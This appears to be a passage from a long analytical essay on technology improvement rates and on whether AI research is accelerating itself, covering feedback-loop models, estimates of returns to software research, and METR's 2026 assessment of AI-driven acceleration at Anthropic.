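The model assumes that effort keeps growing, so it doesn't show that effort is unimportant. In each step, inventors try more combinations, in proportion to the ideas they already have. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that growth would be "choked off" without this increase in effort.

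The formula also gives too low a value of r for chips. Density rises with the square of the shrinkage, so A is 2, and d can't be less than 1. If the pool of ideas had grown only as fast as the chip industry's own research, r could not have exceeded 2. The measured value of 5 suggests that the industry took many of its ideas from elsewhere. Benson and Magee's patent data fit this explanation, since about 90% of the patents that a typical technology cites come from other fields.

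### Selection, measurement and cause

Five technologies are a small sample, and they are well known partly because they once improved quickly. The larger data sets have a similar bias. The economist William Nordhaus said in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* that "history is written only about the victors", because products that fail in the market never enter the data. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures. Triulzi and Magee calculate growth only from results that broke the previous record, so their growth rates leave out any plateau at the end of a series. Typical technologies probably improve more slowly and stall more often than these samples suggest.

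The choice of measure can also affect how fast a technology appears to improve, and for how long. Between the DC-3 and the Boeing 707, airliners' cruising speed rose by about 5% a year, then stopped rising. Triulzi and Magee's measure for aircraft multiplies speed by the number of passengers, and it grew by 12% a year up to 1975 because airliners also got bigger. However, *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports that a technology's rate of improvement is similar whether researchers divide its performance by cost, volume or some other constraint. Lithium-ion batteries are a clear exception, since their price has fallen much faster than their energy per kilogram has risen.

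It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement production causes. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that analysts who use a simple learning curve credit production with gains that came from research. Suppose that production and research effort both double every two years, and that each doubling of either one cuts cost by 10%. Cost then falls by 19% every two years, and an analyst who looks only at production will report a learning rate of 19%, almost twice the true 10%. A model with separate terms for production and research avoids this mistake only if the two have grown at different rates.

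Comparing forecasts doesn't resolve this either. Lafond and colleagues find that Wright's law and Moore's law usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Nagy and colleagues also tested a rule based on annual instead of cumulative production, and it did almost as well, so part of the apparent learning may come from larger factories. The best evidence that production does lower costs is still the study of American wartime production.

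Forecasters also disagree about whose experience lowers a country's costs. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares a version of Wright's law in which all countries learn from the world's installations with two in which each country learns only from its own. If learning is local, costs diverge between countries whose installations grow at different rates.

### Questions for a new case

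An analyst can tell little about a new exponential technology's future from the shape of its curve, and so has to look at what produces the growth. That depends partly on the strength of the feedback loop, meaning whether a better product gives its own designers more time or money, and how much more. For aircraft speed, the answer was clear long before the records stopped.

How fast returns diminish also matters. Returns on battery density were so low that even a strong funding loop could not have produced acceleration, while a much weaker loop could have been enough for chip density.

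How much a technology can still improve depends on the measure, and physics is a better guide to this than the past trend. An analyst who looked only at rocket exhaust speed in the 1970s would have missed how far launch prices could still fall.

Finally, the histories differ in which input grows slowest. For launch it was customer demand until SpaceX created its own, and for sequencing it is increasingly the work around the machine. Improving the other inputs achieves little until the slowest one grows or engineers find a way to do without it.

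## How AI research feeds back into itself, and how strong the loop must be

Of the five technologies, chips came closest to speeding up their own development, but they only run the software their designers use. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can already do part of their designers' work, including writing and debugging research code, running experiments and analysing the results. If they learn to do the rest, an AI company could enlarge its research staff by running more copies of a model.

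Progress would still accelerate only if k × r exceeded 1, as with any other technology. Two analyses from the autumn of 2026 put AI fairly close to this threshold. Whether AI is above or below it depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that rate differ several-fold.

### From better algorithms to better researchers

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well on huge amounts of data. This takes a lot of computing power, or compute, but better algorithms and data reduce the amount needed. If a developer can reach last year's level of capability with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

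Developers usually use such a gain to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. The new model takes over more of the researchers' work or does it better, so developers test more ideas and find further improvements to the algorithms, which go into the next model. Running models more efficiently also helps, because the same hardware can then support more AI workers at once.

AI companies also have a funding loop. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but investors still supply most of their budgets. This loop is slower because companies must first use the money to buy chips and build data centres. Most analysts therefore first ask whether better software could keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion.

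Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the arithmetic with an imaginary laboratory that AI runs alone. The laboratory starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers, and each later doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers again. Each doubling takes more papers than the last because researchers find the easy ideas first. The table compares a case in which the number of papers needed triples with each doubling and one in which it rises by half.

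| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, rising by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the first case r is about 0.6 and progress slows. In the second r is about 1.7 and progress speeds up.

Doubling efficiency doubles the research staff in this example, so k is exactly 1 and the outcome depends only on r. Even if r were below 1, progress could be fast for a while. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, five doublings, or a 32-fold gain, would take about 300 days.

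People still do much of the research at real AI companies, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds less than 1% to research effort. To judge how strong the loop is now, we need an estimate of k.

### Three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into links and measure each as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

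(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The first term is r. The other two multiplied together are k.

Capability has no natural unit, so they measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. One point is a small step. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7.

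They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. The effort figure comes from staff numbers at leading companies and from growth in experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas.

The estimate of how capability responds to compute comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of it. Multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points to the index, so doubling it adds about 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

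With r at 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice the research effort. The 4.5 points gained from one doubling must therefore be enough to double research effort. This requires a gain per point of

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

or about 15%. By this calibration, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual gain is much rougher. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with Claude Code, its first coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself. Studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers faster. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a researcher uplift of about 4 from Claude, meaning that they got four times as much useful work done. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

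ln(4) ÷ 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. That makes k about 0.56, and with r at 1, k × r is also 0.56. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, the uplift would have had to be nearly 12.

Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold uplift is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Labour is only one input to research, so quadrupling engineers' output raises total research effort less than fourfold. The engineers were also rating a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points may not match the gain they described. The first two problems each mean the true figure is probably below 9%.

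With k × r at 0.56 and outside effort growing steadily, progress would still settle at about 2.3 times the rate it would have without the loop.

The cost of AI labour offers another check on k. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older data that one more index point is worth as much as 15 to 30% more AI workers. If running AI workers takes up a tenth of the research budget, a point adds only about a tenth of that percentage to total effort, or 1.5 to 3%. For a point to add 15%, AI workers would have to account for at least half the budget. AI companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still small compared with spending on salaries and experiments.

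OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is one reason Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. They also point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were too weak to help. In one comparison of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 made better decisions than human researchers half of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

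An average over 16 points could hide such a change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added 17%, which is above the threshold. But a rapid increase in AI labour also means research effort is now growing more than threefold a year. In that case r is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%, unless algorithmic progress has sped up too.

### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

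Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks, so getting better at a task AI could already do counts as efficiency. Tadepalli rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which is implicit in measuring research effort with a single figure. Under that assumption, some number of first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

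Suppose a company has 100 researchers and AI can do half of the research tasks. Even if AI labour became free and unlimited, people would still have to do the other half. In Tadepalli's model, the company could then produce at most as much research as 590 researchers without AI. The limit would be only 200 if extra work on one task could never make up for a lack of work on another. Efficiency gains alone would stop helping as output approached the limit.

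Now suppose AI can do 99% of the tasks, but the company's hardware can run only enough AI workers to match 100 people. The company then has the equivalent of at most 200 researchers. Teaching the AI more tasks would only spread the same AI workers across more tasks. A fixed workforce can't keep up as ideas get harder to find, so capability gains alone aren't enough either.

Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns, both of which must exceed 1 for progress to eventually accelerate. The efficiency return is the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The capability return is the same measure for the limit that human-only tasks place on output.

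The efficiency return is simpler to calculate. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year in Tadepalli's central estimate, and the number of staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency's growth rate by the logarithm of staff's gives 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that a model completes half of the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Using 96 tasks that METR had people complete, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. These estimates give a return of 3.45.

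| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in published work. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because it depends on how the ranges were chosen and the data are too poor to support a probability estimate.

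The high capability return is based on few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours, so the calculation assumes that projects lasting weeks or months follow the same pattern. If the fit includes every task longer than one hour, the capability return drops to about 1.4, which is still above the efficiency return. The efficiency return is lower in 80% of the simulations.

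Tadepalli's model omits experimental compute, which could hold research back if AI labour can't replace it. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether AI labour can replace compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Tadepalli's model could also understate AI's effect on research, because it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only an efficiency gain on one task. Some forecasters expect this ability to drive an explosion.

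Tadepalli seems more optimistic about acceleration than Cunningham and colleagues mainly because the two papers use different values of k. Their values of r are nearly the same. Cunningham and colleagues estimate k for the recent past, when people still did most of the research. Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run if AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough. In that case, research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, so k approaches 1 and the outcome depends on whether r is above 1. AI could therefore be below the threshold today and cross it later without any change in r.

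### Earlier estimates of r for software

In 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The range for chess is a 95% interval, and the other four are 90% intervals.

| Software | r | Range | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | efficiency grew 55% a year, 2013–2024 |
| Image recognition | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 |
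| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | ninefold gain, 1998–2018 |

Chess has by far the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure the playing strength of each new version. Erdil and colleagues converted the gains in strength into the increase in computing power that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes. Doubling the number of tests raised the rate of progress by only about 31%, which suggests a lot of duplicated work.

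For each of the other four, the only data were an average rate of progress and a count of the people who had published papers on the subject. Each estimate of r began with a very wide range of possible values, narrowed by that one observation. The figure for logic-puzzle solvers is especially weak because it combines a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for chips.

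Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess result the most weight and treats it as weak evidence against an explosion. It also notes that some of these measures don't match the theory well. An explosion needs AI that takes less compute to run, but the image-recognition data track the compute used for training, and the reinforcement-learning data track how much experience a program needs.

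Forethought gives more weight to language models. It estimates that their efficiency doubles about every six months, not counting many improvements made after the main stage of training or entirely new abilities. Its best guess for r is 1 to 4. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware is fixed, because researchers would no longer gain compute for their experiments.

Counting papers or researchers is a poor way to measure effort. Many language models depend on a technique called residual connections, which came from image recognition, so a count of language researchers would miss some of the relevant work. A wider count would include many people whose work is unrelated to language models. Erdil and colleagues add that narrow counts usually grow faster, because new fields start small, and that faster growth in effort leads to a lower estimate of r.

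Tadepalli's sources show how much this choice matters. Efficiency growth is the same in every row below.

| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 1.2-fold | 4.4 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 1.07 |
| Staff and compute at leading companies | 3.2-fold | 0.8 |

The method of calculation can matter as much. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing 23%, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 from a model that tracks how the two changed over time. Simple division works only if both have grown steadily for long enough. Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli both use it because they have no detailed history to fit, so their estimates, which are close to the threshold of 1, could easily be off by more than their distance from it.

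### How fast algorithms are improving

Tadepalli finds that the growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

The estimates below come from the surveys in Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues, and a 2026 newsletter by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

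| What the estimate covers | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | – |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | – |
| Pretraining, from 231 published models | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Cost of running open models at a fixed test score, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Mostly pretraining, from scores on many tests | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
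| All of training, Ho's own best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide partly because companies rarely reveal how much compute they used. Researchers usually compare the training compute of models with similar scores, which leaves them with only a few data points. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from another company, and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If progress continued at that pace, efficiency would rise more than 200-million-fold in a year.

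Some of the measured progress may also come from data rather than algorithms. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one. The small model then needs little compute for its level of ability, which looks like a large efficiency gain if nobody counts the compute that went into the large model.

Another problem is that some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025 by retraining older designs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as its predecessor in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. If that trend held up to the scale of large modern models, the gain would be more than 20,000-fold. This is a bold extrapolation, since the largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of that compute.

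Of the estimated efficiency gain of nearly 7,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, all but a factor of 2.6 comes from changes whose benefit grows with scale. If this is right, much of what looked like steady invention came from using a few inventions with ever more compute, and efficiency would improve much more slowly on a fixed stock of hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a possible way round this. Researchers may have found so many methods that suit large training runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. If their compute were fixed, they might look for and find methods that suit that amount.

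The next table puts different growth rates into Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. Research effort still triples each year, and each index point still adds 9% to research effort.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain per index point needed | k × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9.4% | 0.9 |
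| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The loop would already sustain itself if efficiency grew more than about sevenfold a year, a rate within the ranges that several studies estimate. At 1.5-fold a year, it would fall far short. The 9% figure is probably too high, and a lower figure would raise the threshold above sevenfold.

Ho's guess of tenfold growth therefore seems to favour an explosion, but after surveying the evidence Ho thinks one is less likely than before, because so much of the measured progress may depend on growing compute. The calibration attributes all efficiency growth to research effort. If larger training runs produced part of it, the values of r in the table are too high, and the true values in the bottom rows could be below the threshold.

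### Why a lower r can go with a stronger loop

Most estimates of r for AI software lie between about 1 and 4, compared with about 5 for chip density. Forethought cites an r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, the type used for AI, though it thinks both may be too high. Finding new ideas therefore seems to get harder more quickly in AI software than in chips.

These figures use different units, however. The density figure compares transistors per chip with research spending adjusted for wages. Forethought's hardware figures compare computing power per dollar with cumulative research spending, and the AI figures mostly compare training compute saved with the number of staff or papers. Comparing k × r is safer because it doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

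For chips, the funding loop produced a k × r of at most about 1. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 for AI excludes funding and counts only models' contribution to research. AI's tool loop also has much more room to strengthen, because a chip can only ever do part of an engineer's work. If AI did all the research, k would reach 1, and even an r slightly above 1 would be enough for acceleration.

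## What has been measured inside AI companies

Estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development have mostly relied on public benchmark scores and engineers' impressions. In autumn 2026, METR gathered better evidence inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. METR attributes most of the increase to AI, though its critics attribute less than half. Nobody has yet measured progress that would keep accelerating without more people and hardware.

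### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time workers spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

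METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite test score that Cunningham and colleagues used.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
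| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | about 2 |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger uncertainty comes from how the index treats difficulty. A rise from 80% to 90% on a test represents more progress if the last tasks are much harder than the others, and analysts have to assume how much harder they are. Different assumptions produce most of the spread from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

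The figure of 1.4 for all developers also raises doubts about the baseline. METR says the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster by comparison.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He notes that this also made it harder to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate, which an analyst could still argue using public models alone.

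METR based its final judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that the pace was about twice the earlier one, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can grade, and it is uncertain how far it applies to open-ended work.

### What caused the increase

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the change. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration.

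Anthropic's employees disagreed with each other. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers had seen early signs of such contributions.

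Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI can sustain its own acceleration. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

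METR had other constraints. Anthropic could decline requests and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. One METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed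 that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From twice the progress to ten times the researcher

If AI doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates in three steps that this multiplier is about ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

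The first step is to separate software from hardware. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, and Cotra assumes that AI speeds up only the growth of efficiency. Suppose that better software normally contributes two doublings a year and extra training compute contributes one. To double the total from three to six while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute five, or 2.5 times as many as before. If software and compute each contributed half of the original progress, software would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a wider range, two to three times, because the overall acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

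Next comes the difference between research and researchers. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that

research effort = labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

She also assumes that AI does not change how fast experimental compute grows. Labour then has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so doubling the pace of software progress takes four times as much labour.

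The last step adjusts for ideas getting harder to find, which makes researchers need a growing uplift just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, they would need an uplift of around ten, but stresses that the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

The adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find depends on r. The table applies the research equation to Cotra's assumptions, with λ = 1. Efficiency triples every year before the acceleration, and the faster pace then lasts six months.

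| Speed-up of software progress | Uplift needed at the start | After six months, r = 4 | r = 2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 6 | 9 | 14 | 32 |
| 3 times | 9 | 16 | 27 | 81 |

In the middle row with r = 1, efficiency rises about fourfold in six months instead of 1.7-fold, so it ends up 2.3 times as high as it otherwise would. Research effort must then be 2.5 × 2.3 = 5.7 times its normal level, and the square of that is 32.

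Cotra's tenfold uplift therefore fits a fairly high r or a software speed-up near the bottom of the range. It is also close to the average answer of about 12 in Slack polls that asked Anthropic employees in October how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. But people voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### Did AI or extra compute do the work?

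The assumption about experimental compute is the easiest to question, because a company whose researchers suddenly produce many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), a reply published on 28 November, argues that this leaves AI responsible for less than half of the acceleration.

The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which

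software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes every researcher K times as productive. Each unit of compute becomes more useful, because researchers have more ideas to test with it. If the price per unit stays the same, the company should keep buying compute until it has K times as much. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. With K = 3, the researchers' higher productivity multiplies progress by 1.83 and the extra compute multiplies it by another 1.64, for a total of 3.

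On a logarithmic scale, where these factors add up, higher productivity accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI:

0.80 × 0.55 = 44% from AI, and 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% from research compute

Other causes account for the remaining 20%. To triple the initial pace of software progress, researchers need a threefold uplift if compute grows in step, but a 7.4-fold uplift if it does not.

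METR's finding on training compute concerns a different use of the hardware, so it does not settle the matter. Denain and Wu explain that before the final training run, a company spends a long period testing ideas, generating training data and training models that it never releases. METR also reported no significant shortage of compute for these experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can expand the supply, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary on a news site. But one researcher METR interviewed said that they were now held back only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

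The weakest part of Tadepalli's argument is the constant price of compute. A company that wants more for research has to buy scarce chips or take capacity away from customers and training, so each extra unit probably costs more than the last. Barlark lists how far the assumptions would have to change before AI's share of the split rose from 55% to 80%:

- The cost of an extra unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of the amount used. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, AI's share would stay below 75% even with a fourfold rise.
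- Or Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best possible expansion after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company that reviews its use of compute constantly.
- Or labour would have to matter far more than compute, with a split such as 90 to 10. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite, because AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute.

If a fifth of the acceleration came from other causes, AI would account for only 64% of the total even with an 80% share of the rest. METR's figure of 80% of the total is easiest to defend if METR counted the extra compute as an effect of AI, reasoning that it would have been of little use without AI's help. Tadepalli considers this a possible reading.

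Anthropic could probably afford the expansion. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, which gives it more money for compute. If revenue paid for the expansion, part of the acceleration came through the funding loop, and that part would disappear if the stock of hardware stopped growing. An uplift of K would then speed up software progress by a factor of only K^0.55, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. Tadepalli therefore sees a stronger case for regulations that limit research compute.

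### What eight times as much code means

Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, wrote a note estimating what this implies for researcher uplift, but some METR colleagues dispute its conclusions.

Kwa starts by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time on coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that the new code is as good as the old. If coding and other work matter equally, uplift is the square root of the eightfold increase in code, or √8 ≈ 2.83.

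The uplift hardly changes with how well extra code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding once it gets faster and put the time saved into other work. AI must then have made coding about 23 times as fast for total code output to rise eightfold, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so AI needs to make it only about four times as fast, and the uplift is 3.07.

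Code quality makes more difference. AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most, which brings Kwa's estimate down to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code can also be longer than necessary. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same held at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be about 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2. Kwa doubts that length explains most of the rise, because output per person grew from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters, when AI was already writing most of the code.

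People may also write code that they would not have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks, and completely reworking a project's statistics for one check. Such code raises the count but adds little to the research. Writing code with AI is fun, so people may do too much of it.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. In Greenblatt's formula with compute held fixed, this speeds up research by 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7 times. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that the acceleration was well short of a doubling.

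Kwa's uplift figure of 2.5 for the spring and Cotra's figure of ten for the autumn are hard to reconcile, even though they measure slightly different things, because uplift would have had to quadruple in about half a year. A larger contribution from research compute, as Tadepalli proposes, would narrow the gap.

### Why people overestimate their own speed-up

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful the person's total work has become. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the project did not need the display.

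The median speed-up was threefold, but the median gain in value was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on how the question was worded. In response to one version of the question, respondents put the gain at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5-fold in March 2027.

Even the figures for value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know this research best, reported lower gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

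In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026, but people may still misjudge their own speed as badly.

Anthropic's surveys have had further problems. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey cited in the company's February risk report and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. The company had also counted one missing answer as a no. Surveys for two of its models had fewer than 20 respondents. After the company published the fourfold uplift that employees reported for Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked it either to say whether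 it believed the figure or to stop publishing such surveys.

The next table shows how far apart the measures are.

| Source | Period | Increase | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code count | April–June 2026 | 8-fold | code merged per contributor |
| Kwa | April–June 2026 | about 2.5-fold | researcher uplift from coding agents |
| METR's survey, speed | early 2026 | 3-fold | time saved on tasks |
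| METR's survey, value | early 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold | usefulness of total work |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | October 2026 | about 12-fold | employees' impression of their own speed |
| Cotra | October 2026 | about 10-fold | uplift needed to double progress |
| METR's assessment | since October 2025 | 1.9-fold | pace of gains on the capability index |

### The share of research that Claude leads

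Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed measures that depend less on impressions. They cover how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. By Anthropic's count, Claude led under 1% of the research in February 2026 and 26% in September.

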